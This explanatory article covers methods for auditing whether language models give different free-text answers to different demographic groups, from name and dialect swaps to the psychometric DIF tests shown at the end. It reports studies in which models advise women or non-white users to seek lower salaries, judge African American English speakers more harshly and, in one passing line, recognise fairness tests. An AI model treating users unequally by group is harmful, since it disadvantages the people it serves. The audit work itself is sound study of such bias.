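# Measuring how language models' free-text answers differ between demographic groups

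## What is being compared, and why one pair of answers proves little

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them about jobs, money, illness and family. Many requests carry some sign of who is asking, such as a name, pronoun, age or dialect. To test whether these signs change the answer, researchers run an audit. They write one request, make copies that differ only in what they signal about a person's demographic group, and compare the answers.

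This method predates language models. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent employers thousands of fictitious job applications, and white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) places its audit of ChatGPT in the same tradition. Chatbot answers are harder to compare than yes-or-no callbacks because they run to several paragraphs, have no answer key, and vary when the same question is asked again.

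### An invented example

A user writes, "A company has offered me a job as a marketing manager. How should I negotiate my starting salary?" and signs with a first name. This example and all the numbers attached to it below are invented.

The underlying request is the *scenario*. An auditor signs it with either a name associated with women or a name associated with men. Each signed version is a *demographic prompt variant*, the signature is the *group cue*, and two variants of the same scenario make a *counterfactual pair*. The first answer to the woman's name suggests asking for 8% above the offer and raising flexible hours. The first answer to the man's name suggests 12% and stock options. But when the auditor sends the woman's version again, the answer suggests 12% and stock options, so the difference between the first two answers may be random variation rather than an effect of the name.

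Neither answer is bad advice, which is typical. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 86,000 requests for negotiation advice to leading models. The models recommended higher salaries to men and gave more weight to flexibility and caregiving for women. Each recommendation was plausible taken alone, and the difference was visible only across many answers.

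### Three reasons two answers can differ

The first is *sampling variation*. The model draws its answer at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, write S(x) for the distribution of answers a system can give to prompt x. Someone who queries once, edits the prompt to x′ and queries again has one draw from S(x) and one from S(x′). The edit may not have caused any of the difference between them.

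A single pair of answers is weak evidence of bias. Suppose a model mentions flexible hours in half of its answers, whether the signature is a woman's name or a man's. In one counterfactual pair in four, the woman's answer will mention flexible hours and the man's won't, by chance. Now suppose the name matters a great deal, and the model mentions flexible hours in 70% of answers to women's names and 30% of answers to men's. The same result then appears in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7). Seeing it once therefore favours a very large bias over no bias by only about two to one. It is just as easy to miss a real bias, since even with one this large, both answers or neither mention flexible hours in 42% of pairs, and only the man's answer mentions them in another 9%.

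Eloundou and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-4o-mini, before its reinforcement learning, "What is 44:4". The answer to "Melissa" mentioned adults and infants, and the answer to "Anthony" mentioned chromosomes and genetic algorithms. They warn against concluding anything from one or two such responses. Their measure of harmful stereotypes subtracts the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotypical ones. In the invented example, that gives 49 − 9 = 40 percentage points, which equals the gap between 70% and 30%. The measure is zero when the name has no effect.

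An auditor could try to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the model setting that controls it, or by fixing the random seed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these methods brittle and notes that a lower temperature also changes the average result. An audit at temperature zero would therefore describe behavior that ordinary users may never see. Averaging over many answers reduces the randomness without changing the expected result.

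How much of the variation comes from sampling depends on the measure. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that repeated sampling from the same model explained 34% of the variance in how many ideas an answer contained, while the prompt explained 4%. For the originality of the ideas, sampling explained 11% and the prompt 36%.

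The second reason is *prompt sensitivity*, a model's tendency to change its answer after any rewording, even one that keeps the meaning. Stable answers do not rule it out. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked the top 20 genes from one fixed table under two closely similar prompts. For some models the two lists nearly coincided and for others they hardly overlapped, even where each prompt alone gave very stable lists over repeated runs. (The two prompts did differ slightly in emphasis, so wording may not explain all of it.)

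An auditor can measure the two separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) defines one spread over 10 random seeds with the wording fixed, and another over 30 wordings at temperature zero:

σ_seed = std(r₁, …, r₁₀)  and  σ_prompt = std(r₁, …, r₃₀),

where each r is one response turned into a number and std is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. For the salary question, r could be the recommended percentage. With only one run per wording the two can blur together. *Brittlebench* (2026) used a single run per item and wording, and so treats its figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper bound, because leftover randomness ends up in it.

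The third reason two answers can differ is the group cue, which is what the audit is trying to measure. Changing a signature to change the cue also changes the wording, so a single pair of answers can't separate the two effects. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Compared to What?* that a model changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence.

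The cue's effect also depends on how the request is worded. Eloundou and colleagues took a real user's request for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects changed with the user's name. When they replaced "5" with "some", the mix was the same for both names. An auditor who tried only one of these wordings would have reached a conclusion about gender differences that was right for that wording but wrong for the other.

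### Whose group it is

In the salary example the name belongs to the person asking, but it could belong to someone else, as when a manager asks what to offer a candidate called Emma. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to the user *first-person* fairness, and fairness to people a system ranks or judges *third-person* fairness. Most older research studies third-person fairness, in loans, sentencing and résumé screening. People probably use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, and findings about one task may not apply to the other. A single request can also involve both kinds of fairness, as when Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily.

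Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, put the same salary question to four versions of ChatGPT, all now old, as either the candidate or the employer. They submitted each of 7,600 prompts 13 times to each version. When the candidate asked, GPT-4 Turbo recommended on average $1,324 more for "he" than for "she", a gap too large to put down to chance. When the employer asked about the candidate, the gap was $132, which chance could easily produce. The gap may have been smaller because the candidate was no longer the user, or because the prompt gave the pronoun differently. The candidate wrote "My pronouns are…", which is unusual in a salary question, while the employer wrote "She has a bachelor's degree".

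### Fairness in symbols

Researchers wrote the standard definitions of fairness for systems that output a decision. Let A be a person's group, Y the true outcome (whether a borrower repays, say) and Ŷ the system's decision. *Group fairness* compares rates between groups. Its simplest form is demographic parity, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write as

P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1).

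Under demographic parity, a bank approves the same share of applicants from each group. Equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates only among people with the good outcome, here those who would repay: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

*Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues introduced, concerns one person rather than two populations. Write Ŷₐ for the decision had that person's group been a. For a person with features x and actual group a, and for every decision y and every other group a′,

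P(Ŷₐ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | X = x, A = a).

Kusner and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if that person would have faced the same chances had only their group and its causal effects been different. They give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like red. If members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse, the insurer overcharges them without ever considering race. The causal effects matter here because, with a different race, the same driver might have bought a different car and paid less.

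*Counterfactual invariance* is the version closest to what auditors do with prompts. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) for the input as it would have been had some attribute taken the value z, and call a predictor f invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Under this requirement, a model's output should stay the same when an attribute that shouldn't matter changes. When the attribute is protected, such as sex or race, the requirement has been treated as equivalent to counterfactual fairness. But editing the signature on a prompt is a poor approximation of the text the person would have written if that attribute were different. A woman asking about her salary might describe her career differently from a man in the same job, and swapping the name leaves the description unchanged. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024),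 in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, object on these grounds to treating edited prompts as a full test of counterfactual fairness. The objection seems right, and it means that a name-swap audit measures only the effect of the name in the prompt.

### Why text does not fit the definitions

Equality of opportunity can't be applied to salary advice, because the metric conditions on a true outcome, Y, and salary advice has none. Salary advice also has no ready-made prediction, Ŷ. The survey *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the general point that group metrics assume class labels, which generated text lacks.

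Requiring identical outputs doesn't help, because a model can recommend the same treatment in different words. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Comparing full probability distributions over texts is also infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces and answers 300 pieces long, the number of possible answers has about 1,400 digits.

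A natural fix is to score how different two answers are and require the average score within counterfactual pairs to stay below a tolerance ε. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, object that this ignores randomness in the answers, and the salary example supports their objection. If a pair scores 1 when its two answers disagree about flexible hours and 0 otherwise, the average is 50% when the name has no effect and only 58% when it has the very large effect (70% against 30%). The tolerance must be above 50% to pass the first model, so it can be only slightly higher if it is to fail the second. Xu and colleagues instead compare the two sets of answers as groups.

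Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, argue that comparing matched prompts is more precise than using group statistics, which are hard to gather and interpret because answers vary and depend on context. That is a good reason to match prompts, but not to collect only one answer to each, since an auditor who controls the prompts can match them and also sample each one repeatedly.

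A workable definition for text comes from Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. Let H(Y) be what matters in an answer Y: its recommendations, assumptions, tone. For two prompts x and x′ that differ only in the group they signal, they require, for every behaviour h,

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′).

The wording may vary as long as the model gives each kind of advice about equally often to each group. They acknowledge that H has no general form. For the salary question, it could be the percentage recommended or whether the answer mentions flexible hours, and a model can pass by one measure and fail by the other. Failing isn't always a fault, because sex can be relevant to a medical question, and then the answers should differ.

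### Chance, size and false alarms

Suppose the auditor counts how many answers mention flexible hours, collecting ten answers per name. Seven answers to the woman's name mention them, and three to the man's. The *null hypothesis* is that the signature has no effect on how often the model mentions flexible hours. If that is true, the names are arbitrary labels, and the auditor can shuffle the twenty answers and split them into two groups of ten. About 18% of such splits produce a gap of four or more in either direction. This percentage is the *p-value*, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis were true, not the probability that the model is unbiased.

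The *effect size* is how big the difference is, here 40 percentage points. If each name gets a hundred answers and the shares are still 70% and 30%, the effect size stays at 40 points, but the p-value drops below one in a million. For amounts of money, a common effect size is Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the spread of the individual values. Born and colleagues ran 20,000 queries per model in the second of their two studies. The salary gap had a p-value below 0.001 in every model, with d between 0.14 and 0.56. If the recommended salaries follow a bell curve, the man's figure would be higher in a random pair of answers only 54% of the time at d = 0.14 and 65% at d = 0.56, so one pair is weak evidence of a gap that is clear across thousands of answers.

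By convention, many researchers call a result significant when its p-value is under 0.05. They accept a *false positive rate* of up to 5%, so when the name has no effect, about one test in twenty will still give a significant result. The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. An auditor who checks 25 topics, none of them affected by the name, has a 72% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. Born and colleagues compared 25 employment terms and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests (0.05 / 25 = 0.002).

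A large p-value does not show that a model answers both groups alike. If the true rates of a feature were 70% for one name and 30% for the other, an audit with ten answers per name would miss the difference about three times in four. Even a large sample can provide evidence against a difference only in the feature measured. Rauba and colleagues make the same point about their own test, in which a null result means no detectable shift under the chosen measure of similarity.

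Repeating one question also can't show whether a difference holds across other questions. Wang separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions, and averaging over answers reduces only the noise in the answers. Ten thousand replies about a marketing manager's salary are evidence only about that question. A claim about career advice needs many scenarios, each asked under both names so that differences between scenarios cancel out. In Wang's example, which compares two models on 164 programming problems, giving both models the same problems and averaging each score over repeated answers reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

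## Writing prompts that differ only in the group they signal

To ask every scenario under both signatures, the auditor must choose the signatures or another way to signal the group. The prompt can state the group outright, include pronouns or a name, use a dialect, or follow an earlier conversation or stored facts about the user. Each of these also conveys information other than the group. The cues that are easiest to control tend to be ones that real users rarely send.

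### Labels and pronouns

The simplest way to signal a group is to name it in the prompt. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before 30 requests for career advice. These labels are unambiguous, and an auditor can change them one word at a time. But people seldom talk this way. Someone who states his sex and immigration status before asking about promotion implies that they matter, so a model that tailors its answer to them may only be responding to what he asked.

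Labels can also have different effects from subtler cues. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared labels and dialect as signals of the same groups, using 2,219 text prompts and two small open models. When the prompt said the user was Black, the models became more cautious and their answers moved further from a reference text. When the instruction was in African American English, both effects reversed. The comparison is partly confounded, because the label version also said the user was a male sales executive, while the dialect version mentioned neither sex nor job. Comparing "I'm Black Male" with "I'm White Male" is safer, since only one word changes.

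Pronouns fit naturally into a request about someone else. But "I" and "my" have no gender in English, so the auditor has to add a line to give the user's own pronouns, and a user who states pronouns may also seem to be of a certain age, workplace or politics. Other gendered words in the request also make it hard to change only the user's gender. If a woman mentions "my husband", changing her to a man makes the couple same-sex, and changing the husband to a wife as well alters the gender of two people.

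### Names

Names are a more realistic signal because chatbots often have the user's name. Eloundou and colleagues point out that the chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name, and that ChatGPT can store a name mentioned in one chat and use it in later ones.

Names that signal race also suggest class and nationality. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, asked 4,026 US residents about 600 full names and collected more than 44,170 ratings of the person's likely race, income, education and citizenship. Respondents thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be citizens than people with white names. They also expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes. If a model gives Lakisha more cautious financial advice than Emily, the reason could be the race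 her name suggests, the income it suggests, or both.

Whether a name's associations with income and education are a flaw depends on what the audit is measuring. An auditor who wants the effect of race alone should choose names that people rate as similar in income and education. An auditor who wants to know what users named Lakisha experience can keep these associations, since those users can't remove them. Crabtree and colleagues allow for both uses.

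A list like this also shows whether people read the names as intended. Respondents identified the intended race 85% of the time for names from their own group and 71% for names from other groups. However, lists made for one country don't work well in another. For Flanders, *Different names, different discrimination?* had 990 survey respondents rate 180 Belgian, Moroccan, Polish, Turkish and Congolese names on traits including religiosity. All these ratings come from people, and a model may associate a name with a different group or with none. An easy way to check is to ask the model to guess the group from each name.

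Models read text in pieces called tokens, and names can also differ in how many tokens they take, which a human reader would not notice. A common name like "Emily" may be a single token, while a rarer spelling like "Emilee" may be split into "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names against the vocabularies of 12 models. Among 7,469 of the more common names with clear group associations, 47.2% of white-associated names were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 17.6% of Black-associated names. The figure was 64.8% for white men's names and 12.1% for Black women's. Rarity and length explained only part of the gap.

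To test whether the number of tokens in a name matters inside a model, Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens from the same race and gender, matched on frequency and length. In hiring, lending, medical and fellowship prompts, the probabilities that three small open models internally gave to words such as "excellent" and "worried" differed systematically within these pairs. A difference between answers about Emily and Lakisha could therefore come partly from how familiar each name is as a string of letters. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that tokens are the cause, because nobody outside the developers knows how often each name appeared in the training data. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) had already examined token counts and name frequency for 5,748 first names in three older models. An auditor can reduce the problem by matching names across groups on both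 token count and frequency.

### Several names, crossed with every scenario

An auditor needs several names per group to show a difference between groups. A thousand answers to Emily and a thousand to Lakisha can only establish a difference between those two names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used 40 full names from a validated list, five for each combination of four races and two genders. They attached every name to 12 applications in each of three fields (hiring, lending and medical triage), which gave 480 prompts per field. Dropping any one name barely changed their main results.

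*Crossing* means attaching every name to every scenario, so that no group gets harder requests. In another invented example, a model recommends asking for 12% more when the job is marketing manager and 6% more when it is receptionist, whatever the name. Crossing four women's names and four men's names with both jobs takes 16 prompts. To save money, the auditor draws only eight of them to send, and the jobs happen to be split unevenly between the women's and men's names.

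| Design | Names | Manager prompts | Receptionist prompts | Average advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Women's | 4 | 4 | 9% |
| Crossed | Men's | 4 | 4 | 9% |
| Uneven | Women's | 1 | 3 | 7.5% |
| Uneven | Men's | 3 | 1 | 10.5% |

In the uneven sample, a model that ignores names still shows a gap of three percentage points. Collecting more answers to the same eight prompts would only make this false gap look more certain. Comparing women's and men's names within each job removes the gap.

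Vohra and Ravikiran made this mistake themselves. In a side test of reworded instructions, they used fewer combinations and assigned names in a repeating pattern that lined up with the order of the applications, so some applications got mostly Black names and others mostly white ones. (Similarly, if names alternate between women and men while requests alternate between two jobs, all the women get one job and all the men get the other.) Under the first rewording, Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and white names 3.43, which looked like bias caused by the new wording. But the applications given to Black names had already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the apparent effect of the rewording shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. They then reran the test with each group spread equally over the applications and again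 found almost no effect.

### Dialect as a covert cue

A user's way of writing can also signal a group, and swapping names doesn't change it. The main study of dialect as a cue is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). It adapts the *matched guise* technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers prompt the model, without mentioning race, to describe the writer of either a tweet, such as one about being happy to wake "from a bad dream cus they be feelin too real", or a standard English version of it.

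Let t be the tweet, v(t) a prompt containing it (for example "a person who says t tends to be"), x a possible next word such as "intelligent", and θ the model. Hofmann and colleagues measure

P(x | v(t); θ),

the probability the model gives to x after that prompt, and compare it between the two dialects. They used several wordings of v to allow for prompt sensitivity.

The test had two versions. The first paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations, so the meaning stayed the same. The second used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. Translation isolates grammar and vocabulary but removes differences in what speakers of each dialect tend to write about. Unrelated tweets are more realistic because they keep those differences, but a biased result could then come from the topics. The two versions gave broadly consistent results.

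Across 12 models, the words most strongly associated with African American English included "lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid". Models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions when the prompt asked about African Americans directly, so an audit that only named the group would have missed this bias.

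The translation of the tweet above also changes "cus" to "because", and plenty of people who don't speak African American English write "cus", so the models might be responding negatively to nonstandard writing in general. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general negative response to dialect or to errors could not adequately explain the stereotypes.

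The models Hofmann and colleagues tested are now old, but the pattern persists. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that nine of ten models associated African American English with more negative adjectives when the speaker was a prospective neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a roommate. Neither study measures advice. Hofmann and colleagues gave the model a third-person task, judging the writer of a tweet, and recorded single words and verdicts. Their results don't show that the same model would give that writer worse help with a cover letter.

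Writing the request itself in dialect would test that, but the result can easily become a caricature. Haq and Saldías began one dialect instruction "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while the standard version just asked for a short one-sentence response. The dialect version is also chattier. They revised such prompts with a language model's help and checked them against published descriptions of the dialect. They acknowledge that native speakers would have written more natural text, but worried that freely written prompts would also vary in other ways. They therefore present their results as evidence about dialect markers, not about how dialect speakers fare.

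### Real conversations as the cue

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations instead of invented cues. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from PRISM, a public dataset that records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They put each conversation before a new question whose answer should not depend on who asked it, such as whether a two-day headache calls for a visit to the doctor. The questions were worded identically for every user, with roughly 100 to 130 in each of five areas: medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts.

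The study tested Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion). It recorded the probability of "Yes" for yes-or-no questions and had the models generate one number at temperature zero for salaries. It then used regressions to adjust for the type of conversation, the chatbot the person had originally talked to and, in most comparisons, other characteristics such as age and gender. It measured *sensitivity*, the share of questions on which a group's answers differed significantly from the reference group's, and *bias*, a difference in a consistent direction across all the questions in an area.

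Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently on a little under half of the medical questions, and in some areas the share of questions with different answers for Black or female users exceeded half. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-white users than to white users, and lower salaries to older users than to younger ones. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Born and colleagues found the opposite when prompts stated gender, but their study also used different models and questions. The salary biases were small, with the largest average gap just over $400.

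The sensitivity figures don't show how often ordinary users would get a different answer because of their group. With a threshold of 0.05 for each question, up to about 5% of questions would look sensitive by chance, so chance could account for part of the 10–20% for non-binary users. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where almost any edit to the prompt could change the answer.

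Many PRISM participants were asked to discuss their values or something controversial, so the conversations used as cues may have differed between groups in topic as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity. Most Black participants came from Africa, and the comparison by ethnicity did not adjust for region of birth, so the results may not apply to Black Americans. Two users' conversations are also not a counterfactual pair, because no one can produce the conversation the same person would have had as a member of another group. The study is good evidence that a realistic history affects later answers, but much weaker evidence about which part of the history causes the effect. The switch from a political argument to a question about a headache is also not very realistic.

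### Stored memory

Chatbots also carry facts from one conversation to the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these memories without an explicit request. It had stored names for 63% of the users and health information for 35%. About half of the memories contained psychological details, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions.

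An auditor can put only a name into the chatbot's memory, which makes the comparison clean but leaves the memory unusually empty. Copying a full memory and changing only the name is more realistic, but a health problem or job that sounds natural for one name may sound odd for the other. An auditor can replay only the first message of a stored chat this way because, as Eloundou and colleagues note, if the new name changes the chatbot's first answer, the user might have written a different next message.

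### Versions with no cue, and combinations

A version of the prompt with no group cue helps show where a difference comes from. If the model recommends 8% with a woman's name, 12% with a man's and 12% with no name, the woman's name seems to be lowering the figure. The right answer isn't necessarily 12%, though, because the model may treat an unnamed user as a man by default.

A prompt with no cue also lacks the added text that the other prompts contain. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), putting a user profile into memory significantly changed performance on tests of emotional understanding in 11 of 15 models, usually for the worse. Some of the gap between a profile and no profile may therefore come from having any profile at all, rather than from the group it signals. A better comparison prompt adds an irrelevant detail. Vohra and Ravikiran included applications that differed only in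 a hobby or a neighbourhood, though models asked about such side-by-side comparisons usually recognised them as fairness tests.

People belong to several groups at once, and looking at one at a time can hide a difference. Suppose a model recommends 12% to younger men and older women, and 8% to younger women and older men. Men and women both average 10%, and so do younger and older users. The difference appears only in the *interaction*, which is the gap between men and women among younger users minus the same gap among older users:

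(12 − 8) − (8 − 12) = 8 percentage points.

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues covered all eight combinations of two ages, two genders and two nationalities. Eloundou and colleagues compared Asian women's names with white women's names, and Asian men's names with white men's names, so that gender differences would not be mistaken for racial ones. They found the largest harmful gender stereotypes among white-sounding names and the smallest among Asian-sounding ones. However, detecting an interaction takes four times as many answers as detecting an equally large overall gap between men and women, if the answers are spread evenly over four combinations and vary equally in each.

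### Scenarios where the answer should not change

A difference in answers counts against a model only if the group should not have affected the answer. Kearney and colleagues had a doctor confirm that the right advice about each symptom was the same for everyone. Their benefits questions included every fact that determined eligibility, and their salary questions gave the job, location, education and experience. When a prompt includes these details, using the group to infer missing facts is harder to justify.

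Open-ended requests are less clear-cut. Eloundou and colleagues argue that names are unreliable guides to a person's group, which is a reason to ignore them, but that tailoring an answer to the likely user might make it more useful on average. If a model suggests an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, readers will disagree about whether that is a stereotype or a reasonable guess. Auditors should decide which differences would be unjustified before they see the answers, because afterwards it is tempting to condemn any difference they find.

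Ready-made prompts save work, but they need the same scrutiny. Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, offer 120,640 counterfactual pairs on 1,438 topics. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, age and disability, and four kinds of request: questions, recommendations, directions and clarifications. GPT-4o mini first reduced each of 1,508 pairs of stereotyped sentences from an older dataset, CrowS-Pairs, to a topic and two groups, such as "emotional sensitivity, gay men, straight men". They corrected these entries by hand in five one-hour sessions, or about 12 seconds per entry, then had the same model write the prompts. They describe no similar check of the finished prompts.

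SCOPE is large enough to be useful for finding topics, but it suits a different question from the one about salary advice. In a typical pair, one prompt is "In your opinion, how does ease of employment affect men?" and the other is the same question about women. The group is the subject of the question, and nothing indicates who is asking. The correct answers may also differ, because men and women face different conditions at work. To test how a model treats its users on this topic, an auditor could write a request for help finding a job that includes the applicant's qualifications, then make one version for each name on a list.

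## How psychometrics tests whether a question treats groups differently

Exam boards face a similar problem when one group passes a question more often than another and they have to decide whether the question is at fault. Psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and traits with tests, has a standard procedure for this. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, applies it. A question, or *item*, shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when people in different groups with about the same knowledge and skill perform substantially differently on it.

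### Why a gap in pass rates is not enough

Suppose strong students pass a question 90% of the time and weak students 50% of the time, whatever their group. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other are strong, the two groups' pass rates are 82% and 58%. Equally able students pass at the same rate in both groups, so the whole 24-point gap comes from the different mix of strong and weak students in each group. Unequal schooling may explain that difference, but rewriting the question would not change it. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) calls this kind of overall gap *impact*, to distinguish it from DIF.

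Testers therefore match people on a measure of ability, called the *matching variable*, before comparing them. ETS normally uses the total score on the test or on a section of it. Zieky argues that scores from a carefully validated test, though imperfect guides to ability, are usually better than the alternatives. Matching on the total could be circular because it includes the questions being tested, so ETS runs the analysis twice. After the first run, it drops questions with high DIF from the total, and in the second it matches people on their scores on the remaining questions. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that this refinement helps when most of the DIF is against one group, but can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced between the groups.

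Refinement can't reveal a bias that affects every question equally, because DIF is always relative to the rest of the test. If all the questions in a maths exam use such dense English that second-language students lose marks, their total scores fall too. The procedure then matches them with native speakers who are weaker at maths, and no single question stands out.

The total can also measure the wrong ability. Zieky describes a maths test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. People with equal totals are mostly equal at algebra, so if the groups differ in geometry, a fair geometry question will show DIF.

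For this reason and others, DIF is not proof of bias. Women taking a licensing exam for nurses may find a question about breast cancer easier than equally able men do. Zieky considers the question fair if every nurse ought to know the answer, but possibly unfair in a test of general knowledge. Statistics can't determine whether a question is fair, so people have to review the flagged questions, and they often struggle to find what caused the DIF. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test questions. The predictions explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups compared. Many of the words the models linked to DIF belonged to minor topics that the tests were supposed to cover.

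### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The most common DIF test is a method that Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for studies of disease. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) examined its use on test questions. The method compares a *reference group*, usually the majority or the group that testers suspect has an advantage, with a *focal group*, which they suspect has a disadvantage. Testers sort people into bands, or *strata*, by their score on the matching variable and compare the groups only within each stratum.

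In this invented example, the people answering a question are divided into two strata, each with 20 people from each group. The *odds* of passing are the number who pass divided by the number who fail.

| Stratum | Group | Passed | Failed | Pass rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | Reference | 12 | 8 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Low scorers | Focal | 8 | 12 | 40% | 0.67 |
| High scorers | Reference | 18 | 2 | 90% | 9 |
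| High scorers | Focal | 16 | 4 | 80% | 4 |

For stratum k, let R₁ₖ and R₀ₖ be the numbers in the reference group who pass and fail, F₁ₖ and F₀ₖ the same numbers for the focal group, and nₖ the total number of people. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the strata:

α = Σₖ (R₁ₖ F₀ₖ / nₖ) ÷ Σₖ (F₁ₖ R₀ₖ / nₖ).

Here the numerator is (12 × 12)/40 + (18 × 4)/40 = 3.6 + 1.8 = 5.4, and the denominator is (8 × 8)/40 + (16 × 2)/40 = 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4. So α = 5.4 / 2.4 = 2.25. Among people with similar scores, the odds of passing are 2.25 times as high in the reference group. A value of 1 would mean no overall difference.

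To see whether chance could produce this, testers compare the number of reference-group passes with the number they would expect if group made no difference. In the low stratum, half of all 40 people pass, so they would expect 10 of the 20 reference members to pass. In the high stratum, 34 of 40 pass, so they would expect 17. The expected total is 27 and the actual total is 30. The test statistic is

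χ² = (|Σₖ R₁ₖ − Σₖ Eₖ| − ½)² / Σₖ Vₖ,

where Eₖ is the expected number of reference passes in stratum k and Vₖ is the variance of that number under chance alone. The ½ is a continuity correction, which allows for the fact that people come in whole numbers. If r and f are the sizes of the two groups in a stratum, and p and q the total numbers who pass and fail there, then Vₖ = r f p q / (nₖ²(nₖ − 1)). This gives 2.56 for the low stratum and 1.31 for the high one, so

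χ² = (3 − 0.5)² / 3.87 ≈ 1.6.

The p-value is about 0.20. To be significant at the usual 5% level, χ² would have to exceed 3.84.

An odds ratio is hard to picture. Dorans and Holland explain that ETS uses Mantel-Haenszel to detect DIF and a second method, *standardization*, to describe it. Testers average the gaps in pass rates across strata, weighting each gap by the share of the focal group in that stratum. In the example, the gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points with equal weights, so the focal group's pass rate is 15 points lower than that of matched reference members.

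Standardization also works for questions that award partial credit. Maeda and Lu write the gap as

SMD = Σₖ wₖ (m_Fₖ − m_Rₖ),

where wₖ is the share of the focal group in stratum k, and m_Fₖ and m_Rₖ are the two groups' average marks there. They divide the result by the standard deviation of the marks. A value of at least 0.17 in either direction that differs significantly from zero counts as intermediate DIF, and one of at least 0.25 counts as large.

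### The delta scale and the A, B and C classes

For questions that people simply pass or fail, ETS converts the odds ratio to the scale on which it measures how hard questions are, called the delta scale:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln(α),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Zero means no DIF, and a negative value means that the question is harder for the focal group than for matched members of the reference group. For the invented question, −2.35 × ln(2.25) ≈ −1.91.

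Zieky gives the rules that ETS uses to sort questions into three classes:

- **A**: the value does not differ significantly from zero, or its absolute size is below 1.0.
- **C**: the absolute size is at least 1.5 and also significantly greater than 1.0.
- **B**: everything else.

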